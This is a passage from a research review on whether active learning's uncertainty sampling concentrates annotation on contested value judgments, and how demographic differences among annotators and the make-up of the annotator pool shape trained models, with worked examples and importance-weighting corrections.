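A model can also be uncertain about items that people find easy. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random selection, and some did worse.

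To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer during training. For 25 to 30 percent of the examples in datasets of this kind, confidence stayed low throughout. The active learning methods picked many of these examples in early rounds and moved on to easier ones only when few hard ones were left.

The researchers then read 100 of the hard examples from each of two datasets. In one dataset, every example required either reading text in the picture or outside knowledge. "What is the first word on the black car?" is easy for anyone who can read, but these models couldn't. In the other dataset, the hard examples either required several steps of reasoning or were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. Only the underspecified questions would probably divide careful annotators,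 and that disagreement would come from ambiguity.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly hard examples, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. On value questions, this means that uncertainty sampling can fill a batch with items the model is uncertain about, few of which annotators disagree about. For example, a moderation model that handles a regional dialect badly might send annotators hundreds of dialect comments that they all label the same way.

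In other cases, the selected items are harder for people too. *dopanim* (2024), which introduced a set of photographs of look-alike animals, recorded how long each person took to label each image. It found that people took almost a second longer on average to label images chosen by uncertainty sampling than images chosen at random. Slower answers suggest harder images, but they don't show that people disagreed.

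### Hate speech, emotions and preferences

Ni and colleagues measured how well models predict disagreement on more subjective tasks. For each yes/no label, they calculated the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers, from both the human labels and the model's prediction, then correlated the two across 1,000 items per task. They trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators who said "yes". They also asked larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, to estimate that share without such training.

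| Task | Small models trained on label shares | Best large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.43 and 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Negative emotion | 0.49 and 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Positive emotion | 0.28 and 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.25 and 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Preferred chatbot answer (HelpSteer2) | 0.003 and 0.02 | 0.23 |

Training on label shares should be ideal for making model uncertainty follow annotator disagreement, since the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the split in labels. It worked moderately well for hate speech and negative emotion but not at all for chatbot preferences, which is consistent with the reward models' failure on the same data. A slur or a political insult is a visible sign that people may disagree about a post, but it may be much harder to learn from the text why people disagree about a pair of chatbot answers.

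Small panels lower all of these correlations. If a population splits 80 to 20, about a quarter of random five-person panels will split three to two, and if it splits evenly, about 6 percent of panels will be unanimous. A panel's variance is therefore only a rough estimate of the population's, and even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. This noise would also affect the hate speech labels, so it probably doesn't explain the near-zero results for preferences.

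*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested language models that score answers in place of people. It compared how widely a model's possible scores and human scores were spread on 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. When researchers read pairs of answers from this dataset that annotators had disagreed about, length was the most common cause, so the model's uncertainty did not track the most common source of human disagreement.

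How a developer gets the estimate from a large model also matters. Ni and colleagues either asked the model what percentage of annotators would say "yes" or had it label the item ten times and counted the answers. Asking directly gave the higher variance correlation in 95 percent of comparisons. Uncertainty sampling is usually closer to the second method, because it uses the spread of the model's own answers rather than its estimate of other people's.

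Longer reasoning did not help models predict human disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared conventional chat models with models trained to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items where the minority made up between a third and half of annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. The researchers also read 40 items on which a reasoning model and a chat model had given different predictions. They found that the reasoning model's predictions were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

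*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports a positive correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement across 23 emotions, rather than across individual posts. The 95 percent interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.78 with label shares and 0.14 to 0.84 with single labels. These intervals are too wide to show whether the form of the labels mattered. Selecting posts by entropy led to a final accuracy of about 0.458, compared with 0.454 for random selection.

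### Moral dilemmas

Language models are often confident about moral dilemmas that divide people. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, averaging 32 human verdicts each. For each dilemma, they asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers between models and people.

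The GPT models were the closest single models to people, with an average difference of 0.25. The difference was small where people nearly all agreed and rose to about 0.34 where they split almost evenly. Some rise is inevitable, because a model that always gave the majority verdict would differ from people by only 0.05 on a 95-to-5 split but by 0.5 on an even split. On nearly even splits, the GPT models were less one-sided than such a model, but much closer to it than to the human split. A difference of 0.34 on an evenly divided dilemma corresponds to giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable", about 84 percent of the time.

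Confidence also seems to have grown over time. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gave 28 models scenarios written to be morally ambiguous, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Most models were highly uncertain, but most OpenAI and Anthropic models were confident throughout. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, 60 times each. Most models now leaned toward obeying the moral rule, and most developers' newer models did so more strongly than their older ones.

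People can agree about an ambiguous scenario, so Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. They classed the human and model answers to each scenario as favoring breaking the rule, favoring keeping it, or close to even. GPT-4o Mini matched people best, but its answers fell into the same class as theirs on only 13 of the 20 scenarios. That figure is rough because the sample of scenarios is so small.

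*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models expressed less indecision than people about which patient should receive a transplant, even when given the option of flipping a coin. The paper included this option to test whether models appear decisive only because researchers force them to choose.

Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 models before and after this training, using general knowledge, reading and opinion questions. Model uncertainty generally had a weak to moderate positive correlation with human uncertainty, and the training significantly reduced this correlation. The researchers could predict human uncertainty better from the models' internal activity than from the probabilities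 they gave to answers, so the models contain some information about human uncertainty that an entropy score misses. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the questions were moral ones.

### Moderation and text coding

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on hate speech, offensiveness, violence and unacceptable comments. They report that every model's uncertainty rose with disagreement between annotators. But the supporting correlations cover only comments for which the model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, and their strength varied greatly between datasets. On these comments, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Uncertainty sampling would tend to pass over such comments, even though no annotator agreed with the model's label.

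Comparing several models may work better than relying on one model's confidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that three people had coded for social science studies. Thirteen language models disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the human coders, and most models were also more likely to change their answers on those texts when the prompt changed slightly. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models agreed with a coder about 89 percent of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66 percent when they did not. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone's answer is harder to predict on a text that divides people.

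### How many contested items end up in a batch

A correlation between uncertainty and disagreement doesn't directly show how many contested items annotators will receive. Suppose the most divided 20 percent of items count as contested, and the loop selects the 10 percent with the highest uncertainty. If uncertainty and disagreement follow a joint normal distribution, the expected share of contested items in the selected batch is as follows.

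| Correlation | Contested items in the batch | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0 times |
| 0.1 | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 37% | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2.6 times |

Real scores won't follow this distribution exactly, so the table is only a rough guide. The best results for hate speech, negative emotion and faces correspond to the bottom row. Those for the tone of news articles and for photographs of objects are close to the row above. For chatbot preferences, small models trained on label shares would be in the top row, and using them to select pairs would send annotators barely more of the contested ones than random selection would.

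In Singh and Pakrashi's counts, people disagreed on 88 percent of the faces that divided the eight models, compared with 72 percent of all faces. For objects, the figures were 85 and 64 percent. Selecting images on which the models disagree would therefore raise the share that also divided people by a factor of 1.2 for faces and 1.3 for objects. These increases could hardly have been large, because one dissenting vote was enough for an image to count as divided, and most images already did. Even perfect selection could have raised the share for faces by a factor of only 1.4.

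Enrichment is therefore most likely when the training data keeps individual labels, the text contains visible signs of controversy, and the model has enough data and ability to handle ordinary items. It is least likely in the first rounds, after training on majority votes from large panels, or when the pool contains many items the model cannot learn.

No published study appears to have measured how much uncertainty sampling enriches for value questions in a production pipeline. The figures from OpenAI's content filter show how often selected samples were undesired, not how often annotators disagreed about them. The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes a loop from Google in which a language model labels a large pool, and experts then receive the cases where examples labeled positive and negative overlap. If the language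 model is as decisive about moral questions as the ones Russo and colleagues tested, some contested items may never reach the experts.

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tests whether label errors hurt uncertainty sampling more when they are concentrated near the boundary between two classes than when they are spread at random. They did on a breast cancer dataset, at six of eight error rates, but not on datasets about banknotes or gamma rays. Because the errors were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often real annotators would disagree about the items that uncertainty sampling selects.

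A developer could measure this fairly simply by having five people label each of 300 items selected by the loop and 300 chosen at random from the same pool. That would take 3,000 labels and usually be enough to detect a rise in the share of contested items from 20 to 30 percent. A second round with the same annotators would show how much of the difference came from slips.

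## How far judgments differ between demographic groups

If every demographic group were divided in the same way, a model would not depend on its annotator pool, even if it were trained on a batch full of contested items. To test whether groups differ, researchers need many labels per item and a record of who gave each one.

### Agreement within and between groups

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected such labels for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part, DICES-350, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most projects collect three to five labels per item. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. They later excluded 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label,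 which left 104.

Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems in each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". About 60 percent of the overall ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". Safety experts also labeled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. In nearly all of those cases, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe".

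Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the same data to test whether people agree more with members of their own group than with everyone else. They measured agreement within a group by Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders by a version of alpha that compares people across groups. They then calculated

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

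A value above 1 means that group members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To see which values could arise by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculated the value.

| Group | Annotators | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Group association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
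| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

No age group or gender had an association significantly different from chance, and among the racial groups only Latine annotators did. Grouping annotators by both race and gender produced associations further from chance, both above and below it. White annotators as a whole showed no significant association because white men agreed with one another unusually often and white women unusually rarely. After a correction for the number of tests, only the association for the nine white men remained significant.

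Agreement was low everywhere. Two people answering at random in the overall proportions would disagree on a little over half of the conversations. An alpha of 0.215 implies that two Latine annotators disagreed on about 41 percent, and 0.189 implies about 42 percent for a Latine annotator and an annotator from another group. So a difference that passed the uncorrected test amounts to one or two extra disagreements per hundred conversations.

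Which group agrees most also depends on the measure. Latine annotators agreed with one another the most by alpha, but Aroyo and colleagues found that white annotators agreed the most when measured by how many people chose their group's most popular answer. Alpha gives less weight to agreement on answers that are common across all annotators.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer divisions in D3, an international dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. The association was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after correction. It was 0.98 for men, 1.02 for women and 2.17 for people who gave another gender, though there were only about 40 people in that last group. At least for offensiveness, where people live seems to matter more than whether they are men or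 women, although agreement within the three regions was only about 0.14.

### Models trained on different groups

Small differences in ratings could still produce different models when the ratings are used for training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotyping.

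With other characteristics held constant, men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages are probably differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, since the regression estimates odds. In that case, if half of women rated an answer above a given point on the toxicity scale, about 45 percent of men would too. If half of white participants rated an answer above a given point on emotional awareness, about 59 percent of Black participants would.

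In the researchers' summary, gender was significant for toxicity and stereotyping, age only for helpfulness, and politics and ethnicity for sensitivity and emotional awareness. Members of each group also disagreed a good deal among themselves. The alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the other groups tested.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than answers from models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by a similar amount.

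Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the original models, while training on majority votes reduced it by 15.8 points. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Its judgments matched human experts' 85 percent of the time, but the scores still depend on its standard for what counts as toxic. They therefore show that different groups' ratings lead to different models, but can't establish which group's ratings lead to a better one. Men and women may also disagree more on prompts about gender than on ordinary requests.

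### Which chatbot ranks best

In *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied preferences on a wider range of topics. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about their background and values. Nearly all of them then held conversations, 8,011 in total, with some of 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values and some on matters that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated the answers from 1 to 100.

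To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues treated each pair of ratings as a match. Their method can be pictured as a walk from model to model:

1. Start at any model and pick a challenger at random.
2. Move to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of matches it has won against the current model. Otherwise, stay.
3. Repeat many times. The share of time spent at each model is its score.

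The models' ranking changed with the people in the sample. When the researchers counted only participants from the United States, Google's palm-2 fell four places from its overall rank. Among people born in Asia, llama-7b fell seven places, a third of the table, and among people born in Africa, mistral-7b rose seven.

Some of this movement must be chance. Kirk and colleagues also drew random samples of 100 people from all participants, and the order changed from one sample to the next, especially in the middle of the table. The top ten models had fairly similar scores, so swapping a few participants could reorder them. The regional rankings are given without margins of error and include regions with as few as 20 participants, so it's unclear how much of a seven-place shift comes from the region.

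Participants also chose their own topics, which differed somewhat between groups. Older people were more likely than young adults to ask about elections, and people in the United States asked about abortion more than people in almost any other region. The ranking of models also depended on the kind of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but dropped many places when people could talk about anything, while the reverse was true of claude-2. In DICES, by contrast, everyone rated the same conversations, so differences in topic can't explain differences between groups.

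Kirk and colleagues also examined who would be worse off if one group chose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 people from the US participants, selected the model each sample rated highest, and checked how other Americans had rated it. Women and non-binary people tended to rate the models chosen by samples of men lower than those chosen by representative samples.

Samples of white participants produced slightly better results for the US sample as a whole but worse results for non-white participants, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement. There was also a limit to how well any choice of model could do, since even the most popular model was people's first choice in only 45 percent of the conversations in which it appeared.

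### Changing the jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let moderators decide whose judgments should count. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system then draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict.

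Eighteen online community moderators designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Compared with the dataset's implicit mix of annotators, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments.

Fourteen percent is a lot of decisions for a large platform, but the other 86 percent stayed the same despite a big change in the jury. The 14 percent may also overstate the effect of the jury's composition, since better predictions may have changed some of the verdicts. Gordon and colleagues attribute the change partly to how much better their system predicts individual jurors, with an average error of 0.62 points against 1.05 for a standard classifier.

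### Predicting one person's answer

If groups answer differently, knowing someone's group should help predict their labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 labels from 5,002 people in the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

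Adding components for the real groups did not help. For men, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here from 0 to 100) was 68.0 without group components, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was significant for any characteristic. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite Biester and colleagues, who found no significant differences between men and women on four labeling tasks.

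In this experiment, however, the training data included at least some labels from every annotator. Someone's age may add little when the model has been trained on that person's ratings of other comments. A harder test is to predict the labels of people who are not in the training data.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran that test on five datasets: DICES-350 and four others covering offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and how intimate a message sounds. They trained an open language model, Llama 3 8B, with one of four kinds of input: the text alone; the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text plus an annotator ID number; or the text plus both.

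For annotators who appeared in the training data, a demographic profile improved predictions slightly, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the number made no further difference. For new annotators, predictions that used the profile were barely better than those based on the text alone.

The researchers found that profiles helped mainly with annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so the profile in effect identified the individual. Profiles shared by many people gave no consistent improvement.

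A simpler approach is to tell a language model to answer as a person with a certain profile, without training it on anyone's labels. When Orlikowski and colleagues tried this, the profile had inconsistent effects. That fits earlier work by Beck and colleagues, who found that such prompts predict individual annotators poorly.

Both studies used only annotators living in the United States, so they could not test region, which mattered in D3. Neither study included politics or religion. Their results are also averages over large collections of text, much of it unrelated to any particular group. According to the 2023 paper, group information should help more when the texts concern those groups. It cites Goyal and colleagues, who found that LGBTQ annotators, for example, tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic.

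Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, found some support for this idea. Their model uses both the annotator's racial group and the group a post is about. On a hate speech dataset, it predicted the judgments of annotators from the targeted group with an F1 score of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that adds the annotator's group to the text as extra words scored 0.55, and a model that uses only the targeted group scored 0.49.

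The relationship between annotator and content may therefore matter more than the annotator's group alone. But the comparison did not include random groups or individual IDs, so some of the gain could come from the model's design. Gupta and colleagues also tried keeping every label within a group instead of using the group's majority. That raised the score from 0.64 to 0.65, about as much as scores varied between training runs.

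### How both results can be true

Two groups can differ in their average judgment even when people within each group disagree widely. The group difference can therefore determine which label an item gets and still be nearly useless for predicting one person's judgment. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from the group's average the "ecological fallacy".

Suppose 56 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B would remove a certain joke, and the groups are the same size. Someone guessing a stranger's answer without knowing their group would do best to always guess "remove" and would be right 51 percent of the time. Knowing the group raises that to 55 percent. Group membership accounts for about 1 percent of the variance in answers.

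But a vote in group A would remove the joke, while a vote in group B would keep it. If 80 percent of A and 70 percent of B would remove a comment, the gap is also 10 points, but both groups would vote to remove it. Knowing a person's group would not improve a guess about their vote on that comment, because "remove" is the best guess for both groups.

The number of annotators also affects the result. A panel of five random members of group A would vote to remove the joke 61 percent of the time, and a panel of five from group B would do so 43 percent of the time. On panels this small, the selection of individuals often matters more than the group they come from. With 101 people on each panel, the figures would be about 89 and 21 percent.

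The studies of averages and of individual prediction are therefore compatible. The results from DICES, D3 and the models Ali and colleagues trained suggest that group differences exist but are mostly modest. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that knowing a person's group does little to help predict how that person will label a given item. So one annotator from a group, or even five, will represent the group poorly.

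### Attitudes as a better guide

People in the same demographic group can hold very different beliefs, and those beliefs may predict their labels better than group membership does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) compared the two. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their identity and seven kinds of attitude, including their views on free speech, the harm of hate speech and racial inequality.

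For the anti-Black posts, squaring each trait's correlation gives the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the trait accounts for. The figures below for gender and race come from converting differences between group averages to the same scale. The shares overlap because many of the traits are related.

| Trait | Rating of "offensive" | Rating of "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | 26% | 33% |
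| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 20% | 28% |
| Support for free offensive speech | 16% | 22% |
| Political leaning | 14% | 19% |
| Gender | 2% | 3% |
| Race (Black or white) | 1% | Not significant |

Attitudes predicted offensiveness ratings much better than gender or race did. On average, Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5, and white participants rated it at 3.59. Political leaning came closer to the attitude scales in predictive power, perhaps because it summarizes a person's beliefs.

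However, the comparison probably overstates the role of attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs includes statements that deny racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism is no big deal, so a link between the two partly reflects the same opinion measured twice. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so some may have tried to make their answers match their ratings. Because each person's score was an average over several posts, the shares would be smaller for single ratings.

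Sap and colleagues' second study came closer to an ordinary labeling project, with 571 posts and six annotators for each. The associations were weaker than in the first study, but for anti-Black posts only those with attitudes were significant or nearly significant. According to the 2025 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues' study of sexism also found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

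Which group gave the higher offensiveness ratings also depended on the post. Annotators who were more conservative rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Adding conservatives to an annotator pool would therefore change which posts a model removes, rather than just making it stricter or more lenient.

Two pools of annotators with the same mix of ages, genders and races could still differ in their views on free speech, and a demographic check would not reveal the difference. Sap and colleagues found signs of such a leaning in PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the scale for racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low.

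### Whether gaps widen on contested items

The figures so far are averages over all kinds of items, but uncertainty sampling favors items for which the model's predictions are nearly even. Its effect on the model therefore depends on how far groups differ on those items.

There is a mathematical reason to expect wider gaps there. Suppose two groups differ by the same amount on every item when measured in log-odds, the scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses for its scores. If the difference is d and the overall share of "yes" answers is p, the gap between the groups' shares is approximately

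gap = d × p(1 − p)

With d = 0.4, the gap is 10 percentage points on an evenly divided item and about 2 points on an item where 95 percent say "yes". The same factor, p(1 − p), also makes near-even items look most informative. So if the model's p is close to the real share, the acquisition function will rank highest the items on which a fixed difference in outlook has the largest effect on labels.

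Real groups need not differ by the same amount on every question. People may be split evenly over a joke for reasons unrelated to their group. The same may be true of disagreements over length, the most common cause of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues coded.

In a related analysis, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) split the texts in each dataset at the median entropy of the human labels and measured how closely the model's predicted ratings matched the real distribution. Information about annotators helped mostly on the more divided texts, and identification numbers helped more than demographic profiles. This shows that disagreement on those texts depends partly on who is answering. But it doesn't show that people divide along group lines, because the model had already seen these annotators and the profiles had served largely to identify individuals.

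None of the analyses described here sorts items by disagreement and then measures the gap between groups. DICES-350 would allow this, since all 104 annotators rated every conversation. A researcher could sort the conversations by the share of annotators who found them unsafe and compare the groups' answers at each level.

The raw gaps would be misleading because chance differences are also largest on items that divide annotators almost evenly. With 23 Black and 25 white annotators, the gap between two groups with identical views would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly divided conversation and about 6 points on one where 95 percent agreed. Shuffling the demographic profiles, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, would show how much of the observed gap exceeds chance at each level of disagreement.

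## How the make-up of the pool enters the trained model

Differences between groups affect a model only through the labels it trains on. The third step in the argument is that selecting near-even items makes those labels depend more on the mix of groups.

### The mixture formula

Let w_g be group g's share of the annotator pool, and let p_g(x) be the chance that a member of the group says "yes" to item x. If the developer assigns annotators to items at random, the chance that a label on x is "yes" is the average across groups, weighted by their shares:

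p(x) = Σ w_g p_g(x)

With two groups, A and B, replacing some of B's annotators with A's changes this chance by

(change in A's share) × (p_A(x) − p_B(x))

The effect of the pool therefore depends on the gap between the groups, not on how much people disagree overall.

The formula assumes that annotators from a group answer like the rest of the group, which may not be true of people who label for a living.

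### Ten thousand comments

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comments and can afford to label 1,000 of them once each. Annotators from two groups, A and B, say whether a comment is acceptable. On 1,000 of the 10,000 comments, the contested ones, 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would say "yes". On the other 9,000, 95 percent of each group would.

If half the pool comes from A, the chance of a "yes" on a contested comment is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If A's share falls to 30 percent, the chance falls to 0.45. The chance on the other comments stays at 0.95. The new pool therefore gives ten fewer "yes" labels per hundred contested comments. The total effect depends on how many contested comments the developer selects.

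| How the developer selects comments | Contested comments among the 1,000 | Expected change in "yes" labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 10 |
| By uncertainty, correlation with disagreement 0.3 | about 210 | 21 |
| By uncertainty, correlation with disagreement 0.5 | about 320 | 32 |
| By uncertainty, with very good scores | 700 | 70 |

The middle rows again assume a joint normal distribution, under which a batch with 700 contested comments requires a correlation of about 0.9. The highest correlations in the studies of news articles, faces and hate speech were around 0.6, so a twofold or threefold increase in the pool's effect is more realistic than a sevenfold one.

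The 50-point gap is also much wider than most measured gaps between groups. With a 10-point gap, the same change in the pool would alter 2 labels under random selection and 14 in the last row.

### More labels from the same pool

Selection does not change which answer the pool favors. On the contested comments, the majority answer flips when A's share of the pool is 40 percent, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. This threshold is the same whether the developer labels 100 of these comments or 700.

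The extra labels make the model more likely to learn the pool's answer. Suppose the model will serve a population that is 30 percent A, but the pool is 50 percent A. In the population, 45 percent would accept a contested comment, but on average 55 percent of the pool's labels will be "yes". If the model treats the contested comments as one kind and learns their majority label, that label will be wrong for the population about 84 percent of the time with 100 labels, 96 percent with 320 and 99.6 percent with 700.

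More labels bring the estimate closer to the pool's 55 percent, but the population's figure is 45. Random variation produces the population's majority answer about one time in six with 100 labels and almost never with 700. If the pool matched the population, more labels would help, because the model's chance of learning the wrong majority would fall from about one in six to almost zero.

Entrenchment is much slower when the groups are closer together. Suppose 56 percent of A and 46 percent of B would accept a certain kind of joke. The majority label again switches to "yes" when A's share of the pool passes 40 percent, but a pool that is half A now gives 51 percent "yes" labels. The model learns the wrong majority about 58 percent of the time with 100 labels and 70 percent with 700. It would take nearly 18,000 labels to reach 99.6 percent.

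These figures also depend on each label coming from a different person. If ten people drawn at random from a half-A source supplied all 700 labels, the result would depend mostly on who the ten were. With the original gap of 50 points, the model would learn the wrong majority a little over 70 percent of the time, and more labels from the same ten people would barely change that rate.

### Models that are too simple

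So far, changing the pool has affected predictions only on contested comments, which requires a model that can distinguish them from the others. A model at the opposite extreme would give every comment the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" labels.

| Labels used for training | Pool 50% A | Pool 30% A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random comments | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 700 contested and 300 other comments | 0.67 | 0.60 |
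| The same 700 and 300, with importance weights | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The right prediction for the 9,000 ordinary comments is 0.95, whatever the make-up of the pool. After selection, the simple model predicts 0.67 for them, and changing the pool lowers that by another 7 points. Disagreement about one kind of comment therefore changes predictions for comments on which the groups do not differ.

A model this crude could not have picked out the contested comments, but another model might have. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) cites an observation by Lowell and colleagues that datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them. A developer may well train a small, cheap filter on comments that a larger model selected for labelling.

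Reward models can have a related problem, in which an answer scores higher than one that every annotator prefers to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that this can happen when the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit can reverse a unanimous preference. Large models learn their own features and are more flexible, though Halpern and colleagues cite an extension of the theorem to richer kinds of model.

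### Weights that correct the selection

The last row of the table uses importance weights, which give a label more influence if its item had a low chance of selection. Contested comments are 10 percent of the collection but 70 percent of the labels, so each of their labels gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.7, or one-seventh. Each label on the other comments gets 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. The weighted average is then the same as for a random sample.

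Without such a correction, an active learner may never find the best model of its type, even with unlimited labels, as *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) explains. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for the usual situation, in which a developer selects items one at a time from a fixed collection and never selects the same one twice:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

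Here N is the number of items in the collection, M is the number of labels the developer will buy, m is the item's place in the order of selection, and q is the item's chance of being picked at that step. If all the remaining items are equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. In the example, the first contested comment has seven times that chance and a weight of about 0.23, while the first ordinary one has a third of that chance and a weight of 2.8.

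The weights work only if every item has some chance of being selected. Ordinary uncertainty sampling always takes the highest-scoring items, so q is zero for the rest, and weighting can't correct for their missing labels. Farquhar and colleagues suggest sometimes picking an item at random, or making selection more likely, but not certain, for high-scoring items.

Weighting improved linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line, but slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits. A flexible network tends to fit its training examples too closely, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the extra emphasis on hard examples partly offset this. Weights can also make estimates less precise. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes them as an extra source of variance. In the comment example, the standard error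 of the overall "yes" share is about 1.15 percentage points with the weighted labels and 0.9 with a random sample of the same size, mainly because only 300 labels represent 9,000 comments.

More importantly for value questions, these weights don't correct for the make-up of the pool. A pool that is half A still gives 55 percent "yes" labels on contested comments, however those comments are weighted in training. The weights make the labels resemble those the same annotators would have given to a random sample of comments.

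### Weights that correct the pool

Correcting the pool requires a second set of weights, which depend on the annotator instead of the item. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow one from survey research:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

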